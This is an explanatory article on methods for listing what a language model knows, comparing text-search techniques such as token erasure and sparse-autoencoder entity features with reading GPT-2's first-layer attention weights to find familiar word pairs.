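# Listing what a language model knows: searching text versus reading the model's weights

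## What it means to list what a model knows

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. In the process, the model learns names, set phrases and facts. Nobody has a list of what a model has learned, because the weights contain no index and the training text, even when published, contains far more than any model retains. To make one, researchers can draw on a corpus (a large body of text, such as Wikipedia), the weights, or the model's answers to questions.

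GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, receives the name " Hong Kong" as two units, " Hong" and " Kong", each with its leading space. Two neighbouring units of this kind form a bigram. To check whether GPT-2 knows this bigram, one can feed in " Hong" and see whether " Kong" gets a high probability, but one has to think of the pair first. Finding every known pair without guessing it is much harder, because GPT-2's 50,257 units make about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, nearly all of them meaningless. The probability check can also miss familiar names. " Antonio" can look unlikely after " San" because the probability is split among " Antonio", " Francisco", " Diego" and others. A method for listing the known pairs therefore needs a better sign of familiarity, and a way to look for it across all the pairs without too much computation.

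### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It processes text as *tokens*, some of which are whole words and others fragments, and its fixed set of tokens is its *vocabulary*. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Libertarian", which reaches the model as "Liber" and "tarian". They examine the hypothesis that the first layers join such fragments back into representations of words and names. If so, the early layers must have some way to tell which tokens belong together, and bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) are a sensible place to start a list.

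*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens to the tokens next. The *embedding* turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position. Each position in the text then has one running vector, the *residual stream*. Every *layer* reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers added. At the end, the *unembedding* converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become next-token probabilities. A complete run from input tokens to probabilities is a *forward pass*.

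A layer has two parts. The first consists of *attention heads*, which move information between positions. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, a head computes (leaving aside normalisation and a scaling factor)

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which token the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. The two are separate, so a researcher can study either alone. At " Kong", a head might attend strongly to " Hong" and copy information about it, so that the stream at " Kong" reflects both tokens. In the first layer, the stream contains only token and position embeddings, so the part of the attention score that comes from the tokens themselves can be computed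 from the weights. Kamoda and colleagues analysed this part in GPT-2 without running a forward pass.

The second part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It consists of *neurons*, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron compares the stream with a fixed pattern of weights, produces a number called its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. Once a head has brought " Hong" and " Kong" together, a neuron can respond to the combination. A filter that lists GPT-2's known bigrams relies on one such neuron in the first layer.

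Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which reduces to the product of two matrices, $W_U W_E$ (unembedding times embedding). This product is a table with one entry for each pair of vocabulary tokens, and at best it approximates how likely each token is to follow each other token. In larger models, the same product still tends to hold pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". So multiplying weight matrices can produce a table of word pairs without using any text. However, the table records likelihood, the measure on which " San Antonio" did badly.

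Researchers also look for a *feature*, a direction in the model's activations that stands for one property of the input. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b .$$

The $d_j$ are the directions, $b$ is a constant vector, and the $a_j(x)$ measure how strongly each feature is present. Training penalises reconstruction error, and it keeps the sum short by also penalising the number of nonzero $a_j$. An SAE learns these directions from activations, which come from running the model over text.

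### Three senses of "know"

GPT-2 might know Hong Kong in the sense that something inside it responds to the name as familiar, that it can supply an attribute such as the continent, or that it can reproduce a passage about the city word for word from its training text. Evidence that it does one of these is weak evidence that it does the others.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied recognition and found SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the model for attributes of each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one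 group than on the other. One of the highest-scoring features for known entities responds to "Michael Jordan", and its counterpart for unknown entities responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

The same experiments show that a model's recognition signal can be present without any facts to recall. Asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, the chat version of Gemma 2 refused to answer, but it made up an answer when Ferrando and colleagues artificially raised the known-entity feature. Their labels still tie recognition to attributes such as birthplace, which a phrase like " ice cream" does not have. For listing bigrams, it is more useful to define recognition loosely, as an internal response that separates sequences familiar to the model from unfamiliar ones, whether or not the model can state any fact about them.

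A model's ability to supply an attribute is a matter of degree. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact and eight responses per question. It says a model *encodes* a fact if most of its gradable answers are correct on at least one of two tasks that supply the original text up to the answer. The model *knows* the fact only if it also passes each of four questions that lack this context, two phrasings in each direction (for example, "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and "Where did Oasis play its first gig?"). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. A count of known facts therefore depends heavily on how the questions are asked. The paper uses "recognition" to mean choosing the right answer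 from several options, which is a test of attributes and differs from the internal response described above.

Word-for-word reproduction has the most exact definition. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string $s$ as *extractable* with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains some $k$-token passage $p$ followed by $s$, and the model produces $s$ when given $p$ and choosing the most probable token at each step. If the training data includes "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. By this definition, " Kong" is extractable from GPT-2 with one token of context if it is the most probable token after " Hong". Only one token can be the most probable after " San", so at most one of " Francisco" and " Diego" is extractable with " San" as the only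 context.

How much memorised text a model reproduces also depends on the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports recovering 1,450 lines of a source file and 500 digits of pi from GPT-2. When the prompt gave the start of *e* and then the start of pi, the model produced 824 digits of pi. Failing to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that some memorised sequences can't be extracted at all. It adds that text counts as memorised only if it, or a near-duplicate, was in the training data. Recognition doesn't have this requirement, since an internal detector can respond to a name that has never appeared anywhere.

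### Listing, testing and tracing

Most studies of model knowledge start from questions chosen in advance. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure, in which researchers sample question-answer pairs or database entries, put them to the model, and compute the fraction it gets right. They object that this has an availability bias, because it can only reveal knowledge on topics the experimenter already had in mind. For example, they found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, holds a good deal of knowledge about art periods and people's hobbies, which a benchmark built from existing knowledge bases would have missed because those knowledge bases do not cover these subjects.

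*Enumeration* means producing a list of what a model knows. A method for it needs a supply of *candidates*, the items it considers, and a rule for accepting or rejecting each. The resulting list may include items that nobody would have thought to ask about, whereas a benchmark such as the one from Calderon and colleagues reports percentages about 2,150 given facts.

Circuit research has also produced studies with "knowledge" in the title that do something else again. A *circuit* is the small set of model components that together compute one thing. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, begin with a fact in the form subject, relation, object, for example France, official language, French. They treat the model as a graph whose edges connect heads, MLPs, input and output. They set one edge $e$ at a time to zero and measure the damage:

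$$S(e) = \log P(\text{object}) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(\text{object}) .$$

If $S(e)$ falls below a threshold, Yao and colleagues delete the edge permanently, and the remaining edges form the circuit. In a medium-sized GPT-2, circuits with under a tenth of the original graph kept more than 70% of the model's performance on the facts used to build them. These circuits help explain how the model recalls a fact, but the method cannot uncover new facts because the ones it uses were chosen from those the model already got right. Enumeration from weights reverses the procedure by starting with a circuit that serves many items and computing which inputs would activate it.

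### Where data enters

A *corpus-based* method takes its candidates from a corpus and uses the model to decide which of them are known. A *dataset-free* method takes its candidates from the weights or the vocabulary. These definitions cover only where the candidates come from, and either kind of method can use data in other steps. Researchers can use data to train a tool, such as an SAE, or to decide what to look for. For example, a researcher who finds a "known entity" feature with an SAE may then search the weights for the circuit behind it, without using the SAE again. Somebody also has to grade the finished list, usually against a reference.

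| Method | Training the tools | Suggesting what to look for | Supplying candidates | Grading the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Often probes or SAEs trained on activations from text; none for word-for-word tests | Labelled examples, or a definition of memorisation | A corpus | Training data or reference lists |
| Weight reading | None in the strictest cases | A few familiar examples, sometimes an SAE result | Vocabulary and weights | Human judgement or reference lists |
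| Direct questioning | None beyond the model itself; other trained models may help merge duplicates | A prompt and a starting subject | The model's own answers | Web search and a second model |

Methods that search text differ in what they require. Some need probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. An erasure score, for example, estimates how much information about a word's separate tokens has been lost from the internal state at the end of the word. A search for text that the model reproduces word for word needs no probes. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses an existing list of such text. The list contains every sample from the Pile, a public training corpus, whose first 32 tokens lead the Pythia models (trained on that corpus) to generate the next 32 exactly. The corpus both supplies the candidates and confirms the results. *Auditing a KB Elicitation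 of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) notes that such measures depend on access to the training data. Outsiders have no such access for most commercial models.

Direct questioning, like weight reading, does not take its candidates from a corpus. In the procedure that *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes, the model generates facts about one subject, and the names in those facts become the next subjects. Hu and colleagues did rely on outside text to grade the results. They retrieved web pages and had a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge whether the pages supported each statement.

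Even the strictest weight-based method depends on text data, because GPT-2's vocabulary came from the statistics of a text collection and its weights came from training on text. "Dataset-free" is therefore a matter of degree, and it is more useful to compare how much outside text a method needs at each of the four places. The source of the candidates matters most for finding unexpected items. If they come from Wikipedia, a phrase missing from Wikipedia can't appear on the list, however strongly the model responds to it.

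### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how good a list is. *Precision* is the share of listed items that are right, and *recall* is the share of all right items that are listed:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right items on the list}}{\text{all items on the list}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right items on the list}}{\text{all right items}} .$$

Suppose a model recognises 10,000 bigrams, and a method lists 4,000, of which 3,000 are ones the model recognises. Precision is 75% and recall is 30%. A looser threshold would normally raise recall and lower precision. Hu and colleagues found the same trade-off when questioning a model, since prompts that draw out more knowledge also lead it to make more things up. They suggest using more cautious prompts or dropping answers for which the model's stated confidence is below a cut-off.

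Both numbers depend on what "right" means. An entry can be right about the world, meaning that the pair is a real name or the fact is true, or right about the model, meaning that the model does recognise the pair or consistently asserts the fact. GPT-4o-mini produced fictional characters such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", which Hu and colleagues count as made up. The entry might still accurately record what the model will assert, and they remark that "belief base" would suit their collection as well as "knowledge base". The two standards differ even more for recognition, because a false name that triggers the model's detector is wrong about the world but correctly shows what the detector responds to.

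Recall is also hard to measure because its denominator is the full list of what the model knows, which nobody has. Hu and colleagues therefore treat what their prompts elicit as a lower bound on the model's knowledge. The usual workaround is to take items from another source, such as the city names in Wikidata, keep those that the model is shown to know by a separate test, and calculate what fraction of them appear in the list being evaluated. The resulting recall applies to Wikidata's city names and may not hold for slang, product names or internet forum phrases, for which an outside reference list may not exist.

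## The case for searching text

Most sequences of tokens never occur in writing, and a method that takes its candidates from a corpus can skip them. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion sequences of three tokens, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,257. An article of 512 tokens contains only 131,328 spans, from single tokens to the whole article, and these include the words, names and phrases its writer used. A corpus-based method can therefore include a name of six tokens as easily as " Hong Kong", while a search through the vocabulary needs some other way to narrow down long sequences.

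A corpus also supplies the text around each candidate. A model's computation at " Kong" depends on all the tokens before it, and a forward pass over a real sentence produces the residual stream at that position for every layer. Researchers can then use the same procedure to look for signs of familiarity in layer 2 or layer 20. Kamoda and colleagues' calculation from the weights alone covers only the attention in the first layer, because later layers receive a mixture that depends on the input. Researchers who have a model's training text can also count how often each candidate appeared in it and compare the count with the model's response.

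### Token erasure

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) used text to draw up such a list for Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two small open models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. They started from words whose tokens mean nothing on their own. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". They proposed that during training a model acquires an *implicit vocabulary*, which maps groups of tokens like these to units of meaning, such as words, names ("Neil Young") and idioms ("break a leg").

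To look for it, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from the model's internal state. They used 428,000 tokens from the Pile and trained a separate probe for each layer and each offset from −3 to 1. The probe for layer $\ell$ and offset $i$ takes the residual stream $h_t^{(\ell)}$ at position $t$ and predicts the token at position $t+i$ by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary. An offset of −1 refers to the previous token, and 0 to the current one. A probe's accuracy shows how well a simple classifier can recover a nearby token from the state at that layer.

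Feucht and colleagues then tested the probes on CounterFact, a set of prompts about named subjects (for example, "Mount Passel is in Antarctica"), and kept the 5,063 prompts that Llama-2-7b completed correctly. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth, but at the last token of a subject it dropped sharply in the early layers. At " Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon had trouble recovering " Star" and even " Wars" itself. They call this effect *erasure* and suggest that it is a by-product of early layers overwriting the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name.

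Two findings count against the possibility that the drop came from the probes seeing too few names in training. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of a name than at the last, whereas too few names should have affected all of them equally. Feucht and colleagues also found that names and other test sequences were about equally rare in the probes' training text. Single-token subjects showed no erasure of the previous token, which fits the merging explanation, since they have nothing to merge. The effect did appear for names in Wikipedia articles and for ordinary words that take several tokens. A linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form, so the erased tokens became harder to read but may still be there.

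To turn the effect into a rule for accepting candidates, Feucht and colleagues measured how much the probability of the correct token $w_{t+i}$ falls between layer 1 and a later layer $L$, which they set to 9:

$$\delta(t,i) = P_i^{(1)}\left(w_{t+i} \mid h_t^{(1)}\right) - P_i^{(L)}\left(w_{t+i} \mid h_t^{(L)}\right).$$

For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the *erasure score* is

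$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}.$$

$D_{\text{in}}$ is the sum of the drops $\delta(t,i)$ over every position $t$ in the sequence and the offsets $i=-1$ and $i=-2$, counting only drops for which the token at $t+i$ is also in the sequence. $D_{\text{out}}$ is the sum of the drops for which that token lies before the sequence's start. The score rises when tokens inside the sequence become harder to recover, and falls when tokens before it do. Dividing by $2n+1$, the total number of drops, makes scores comparable across sequences of different lengths.

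Llama-2-7b receives "Calgary" as "Cal", "g" and "ary", and the name has seven drops. Three come from the state at "ary", for "ary", "g" and "Cal", and all count in favour. At "g", the drop for "Cal" counts in favour and the drop for the token before the name counts against. At "Cal", both drops count against because they are for earlier tokens outside the name. Subtracting the drops that count against helps locate the start of a name. If "Cal" becomes unreadable at "g" and "ary", the fragment "g", "ary" gets a low score because "Cal" lies outside it.

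### From scores to a list

The algorithm then divides each document into segments. It computes a score, $\psi$, for every span and sorts the spans from highest to lowest. In that order, it keeps each span that does not overlap one it has already kept. Single tokens count as spans, so the segments cover the whole document. Finally, Feucht and colleagues collected the segments of two or more tokens that occurred more than once across 500 documents, and averaged each segment's scores.

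This method produced 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 892 for Llama-3-8b from 500 Wikipedia articles. The Llama-2-7b list includes "North Dakota", "Czech Republic", "Kuwait" and "intermittently". It also includes "enn State", which is missing the "P" in "Penn", and "0 Women", which joins the end of a number to the next word.

Feucht and colleagues counted a sequence as right if it was a multi-token word, found by splitting the text at spaces, or a multi-token name marked by spaCy, a standard language-processing library. By this standard, 44.9% of the Llama-2-7b sequences were right, compared with 5% for Llama-3-8b. With Pile documents in place of Wikipedia articles, the figures were about 30% and 3%. Recall was very low. The Llama-2-7b list contained only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the Wikipedia articles and the same share of the names, partly because it excluded any sequence that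 appeared only once in the 500 articles.

The low figure for Llama-3-8b is hard to interpret. Its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens to Llama-2-7b's 32,000, so many words that Llama-2-7b splits into several tokens are single tokens in Llama-3-8b. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8b's implicit vocabulary therefore consists more of long expressions and pieces of code, which neither reference covers. "Gold medalists" and "by per capita income" on its list fit this suggestion. "Elisio de Med", which stops partway through a name, looks more like an error. The list also has "External links", a heading that occurred 69 times in the articles, and "1992 births", the wording of a Wikipedia category, so some entries may be there because of the text chosen.

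Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that there is no authoritative list of the sequences a model treats as units. If an odd phrase scores high, the model may treat it as a unit, or the method may be wrong. Their 44.9% is the share of entries that people would call words or names, and the share that the model handles as units could be higher or lower. They tested only known entities and left open how the score behaves for invented towns or people who are not famous.

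### A partial ground truth for merged tokens

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found a way around the missing reference for words that have their own token. Llama-2-7b has a single token for "poor", but an experimenter can also feed it the word as "po" and "or". The state that the model computes for the intact word serves as the right answer for the split one. They compared the two states near the end of the network by cosine similarity, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. "Poor" scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored only 0.48. The similarity also predicted the model's output. Among the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, the model's most probable next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, against 24% in the lowest fifth.

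They then looked for the components responsible by copying activations from a successful run into a failed one. "Poor" and "error" share the token "or", so the information that distinguishes them has to come from the token before it. For such pairs, copying a single attention output in the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. For pairs that share their first token, such as "folder" ("fo", "lder") and "food" ("fo", "od"), copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention carries information from the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested.

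Whether the merge will succeed can already be predicted from early layers, which is the more useful result for listing. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average state of failed splits from the average state of successful ones, then scored new words by how far they lay along the resulting direction. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In Llama-2-7b, the AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in context.

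This signal is better tested than erasure, but Busigin and Pinter could test it only on words that have their own token. Most of the names and phrases that a list is meant to find, such as "Kuwait" in Llama-2-7b, have no single-token version to compare with. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism handles these.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), which aims to add useful new tokens to a model's vocabulary, changes where the candidates come from. An earlier method, Tokens2Words, considers only whole words from a training corpus, which limits how many tokens it can add and leaves many rare words among the candidates. The paper's method, FragMend, also considers the beginnings, middles and ends of those words, so it can propose pieces that never occur as separate words.

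### Features for known and unknown entities

Erasure indicates that a model has merged some tokens, which is not quite the same as recognising the result. The SAE features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 are closer to a direct signal of familiarity. They gave every feature a separation score, based on its activity at the last token of known and unknown names drawn from 34,734 players, films, cities and songs. For feature $j$ and entity type $t$, the score is

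$$s_j^{t} = f_j^{\text{known},\,t} - f_j^{\text{unknown},\,t},$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of entities in the group on which the feature is active. A feature could score well on players because it responds to something about basketball. To exclude such cases, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature for which this minimum was highest. They found the unknown-entity feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed. They also discarded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile. The best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model.

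A check used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often, as expected if the features track familiarity.

The steering tests asked whether the features influence what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d_j$ to the residual stream,

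$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j ,$$

at the last token of the name and at the markers that end the user's instruction. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and counted refusals by matching stock phrases. Raising the unknown-entity feature brought refusals to almost 100% for every entity type. Raising the known-entity feature lowered them slightly. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, refusals dropped sharply. They ran ten random features at the same strength as a control. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the patterns were similar but weaker.

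Further tests suggest that the features have this effect by changing how much certain attention heads in later layers attend to a name. These heads normally copy the name's attributes to the end of the prompt. They attend less to unknown names, and steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, so the feature probably does more than trigger a refusal phrase. However, the interventions were large, with $\alpha$ set to about twice the usual length of the residual stream vector. They show that the feature can change the model's answer, but are weaker evidence of how much it does so in normal use.

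Ferrando and colleagues tested names they had chosen and did not compile a list, but a researcher could use their known-entity feature to make one. The researcher would run the model over a corpus and record every phrase whose last token activates the feature. The list could include companies, landmarks or songs that are in no database, as long as the corpus mentions them.

Later work has found similar signals with simpler tools. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes linear probes trained to flag fabricated names, dates and citations as a model writes, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The probes did far better than methods based on the model's uncertainty. They also flagged wrong answers to mathematical problems, though they were trained only on entities. A high reading could therefore be a more general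 sign of error, and does not by itself show that a name is unfamiliar to the model.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured how much of a layer's MLP activity was concentrated in a few neurons, in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Computing this signal requires neither an SAE nor labelled training examples. For each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), he used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Concentration separated the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Picking the best layer can inflate this figure, so he repeated the selection with shuffled labels, and 95% of those runs stayed below about 0.70 to 0.74. Concentration also separated the famous names from the obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, so the signal does not depend on invented names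 looking odd.

The same models knew few facts about the people whose names they recognised. From smallest to largest, they answered correctly every time for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes under a strict judge, and for 6, 16, 24 and 33 under a judge that allowed omissions and cut-off answers. The familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model. Brzezinka covers only one family of models and a few hundred names, but the gap is wide enough to matter for a list. A list based on the smallest model's familiarity signal would include nearly all 42 athletes, even though the model met the strict standard for none of them.

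These high scores come mostly from comparing extremes. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities on which the model got exactly one attribute right, Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of their words, and Brzezinka compared famous people with obscure or invented ones. Running text contains many names in between, such as a regional politician or a minor band. A listing method has to accept or reject each one, and tests on clear cases give little guidance on where to set the threshold for doing so.

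### Reading a feature from its top examples

Ferrando and colleagues knew what they were looking for and searched for a feature that matched it. More often, researchers have a feature from an SAE and don't know what it stands for. They usually run the model and its SAE over a large corpus and record how active the feature is at every token. They then sort the passages by peak activation and read the top ones, looking for what the passages have in common. This produces a short description of the feature and a list of words and phrases that activate it.

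A feature found by Ferrando and colleagues shows why this step is useful. They looked for features of the chat model Gemma 2B that differ between questions it answers correctly and questions it gets wrong. The best one, measured just before the answer began, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. The passages that activate it most come from ordinary web text, and include a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", a game with platforms still to be announced, and a patient whose condition the authorities had not disclosed. The feature seems to stand for information being unknown to anyone, which is broader than the model's own ignorance, as the first test alone might suggest.

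*HalluSAE* (2026) uses the same kind of reading to sort a model's errors. It finds features whose activating samples share a type of mistake. For two of these features, the model substitutes one number for another, and for two more, it replaces one entity with another. The samples give each feature its label, which a table of feature weights could not have provided without further analysis.

Top examples can also mislead, because they show only the strongest activations, and a feature may respond to something else at lower levels. If the corpus has little chemistry, a feature that responds to chemical names will seem to respond to something different, or to nothing in particular. Searching text works best when the corpus is large and varied and someone also checks passages from the middle of the activation range.

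### What an open training corpus adds

All these methods could run on any text. For most models, they have to use text other than the training data, because developers rarely publish that data. Two projects have worked with small models whose training text is fully available, so researchers can check whether a candidate appeared in it and how often.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked where English Wikipedia mentions each entity, then trained twelve models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters on the text. To find the mentions, they combined Wikipedia's hyperlinks with software that links names to database entries and software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. They marked about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities and recorded the training step at which each piece of text appeared. Someone studying the Buffalo Bills, an American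 football team, can find passages that call them "Buffalo" or "the team" and leave out those about the city of Buffalo.

Counting by exact spelling is much less reliable than using the annotated index. On a sample of 1,000 entities, the index found more correct passages than string searches for 66% to 80% of entities, as judged by another language model. At least 97% of the index's results were correct, however many passages Gottesman and colleagues requested. Precision dropped to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the standard name, and to 27% for a search that ignored case and included nicknames. A string search of the training data may therefore give a badly wrong count for a listed name, particularly one with several meanings.

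Gottesman and colleagues also used the annotations to test which of several measures of a fact's frequency best predicted a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on factual questions. The best predictor was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer. Counts of the subject alone did worse, as did views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the usual substitute for counts. Frequency still does not determine whether the model has a fact at a given point in training. Between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, the model learned frequent facts at a higher rate than rare ones, but it also lost them at a higher rate, and Gottesman and colleagues have no explanation for this.

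In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) took existing questions and traced their answers back to the text used to train nanochat, a family of small models. That text is FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. For each of 14,180 questions from two standard benchmarks, Natural Questions and SQuAD, they retrieved 100 candidate documents and searched them for the answer. A language model then checked whether the passage around each match answered the question, since a document can mention "Rihanna" without saying who a particular song is about. They call a question *supported* if at least one document passed this check. By this definition, 66.2% of the Natural Questions set and 70.9% of the SQuAD set were supported.

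The models' accuracy agrees well with this split. Without documents to consult, the standard 1.9-billion-parameter model gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the supported Natural Questions and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. On SQuAD, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. Gu and colleagues then grouped the supported questions by how many documents contained a verified answer, from rare (1 to 5) to high (51 or more). In the models with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled from the rare group to the high group. The 561-million-parameter models showed no such rise and got almost nothing right at any frequency, which Gu and colleagues attribute to a lack of capacity.

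The link is a correlation, and questions with common answers may be easier for other reasons. The counts are also limited because the procedure looks at no more than 100 documents per question. The results still show that a corpus cannot serve as the list by itself. The best nanochat model answered only 25% of the supported Natural Questions exactly, so it could not produce most of the answers even though they were in its training data. Searching the text can supply candidates, but each one has to be checked against the model.

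Open training data would also allow a test that Feucht and colleagues suggested but did not run. They wondered whether a sequence's erasure score rises with its presence in the training data. If it does, the score could measure how familiar a name is to the model. Meta has not published the Llama models' training text, so nobody outside the company can run this test on those models. With the LMEnt models, a researcher could compute the erasure score $\psi$ for thousands of names and compare it with the number of times each name had appeared by a given training step.

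## Finding known word pairs in the first layer of GPT-2

GPT-2's first layer receives only token and position embeddings, so a researcher can compute from the weights how strongly any token would attend to any other in that layer. For GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the model, a filter based on this calculation uses the weights and a handful of example phrases to list pairs such as " Hong Kong".

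### Splitting the attention score

GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads in its first layer, numbered from 0 to 11. Before the heads read the residual stream, a step called LayerNorm rescales the vector at each position, mainly by dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries. Kamoda and colleagues folded the other parts of LayerNorm into the attention weights, so only the division remains. Let $e_i$ be the token embedding at position $i$, $p_i$ the position embedding, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of their sum. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then a sum of six terms:

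$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j}{\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j} .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector that comes from the head's bias. The sum leaves out terms that are the same for every $j$, because they cancel out in the softmax that turns scores into shares of attention.

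The first term compares two tokens by content alone. Its values for all pairs of tokens make up the head's *token affinity matrix*,

$$T_{ba} = \frac{e_b^\top W_{QK}\, e_a}{\sigma_b \sigma_a},$$

with a row for each current token $b$ and a column for each earlier token $a$. The matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Strictly, $\sigma$ also depends on position, but Kamoda and colleagues found that the position embeddings have almost the same variance everywhere except at the first and last positions GPT-2 can process. One matrix per head is therefore a good approximation.

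Elhage and colleagues described the product of the unembedding and embedding matrices, which gives each token's likely successors. The affinity matrix works in the other direction, showing which earlier tokens the current one attends to. " Diego" and " Antonio" have separate rows, so " San" can score highly in both.

Sorting a token's row shows its best matches. For "iens" in head 7, the two highest of the 50,257 entries are " sap" and "Al", which make " sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the main example from Kamoda and colleagues has " Peter" first, " Jesse" second and " Michael" third. Their appendix has " Michael" first and " Peter" second, and they do not explain the difference. Both lists start with first names of famous Jacksons. Head 7 also matches " Einstein" with " Albert", and " chloride" with " aluminum", " copper" and " sodium". However, these are selected successes. For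 " chloride", the appendix gives the head 7 tokens at ranks 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and omits those in between, which may be worse matches.

### How well each head separates real pairs

Kamoda and colleagues also tested whole rows of affinity scores against OpenWebText, a public collection of web text built to resemble GPT-2's unpublished training data. For each current token, they counted how often every other token preceded it in the corpus and checked whether the common predecessors had high scores. The true positive rate at a given threshold was the share of these occurrences in which the preceding token scored above the threshold. They computed an AUROC for each current token, then averaged these values for each head. Head 7 had the highest average, at 0.88.

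Kamoda and colleagues counted any two neighbouring tokens in OpenWebText as a real pair, rather than drawing up a list of names or phrases. Each pair also counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so common grammatical pairs may account for much of the result. The 0.88 shows that head 7's weights reflect which tokens are neighbours in web text, but not that GPT-2 recognises a particular pair. Even with this result, many of the top-scoring pairs could be false, because real pairs make up such a small part of the 2.5 billion possible pairs.

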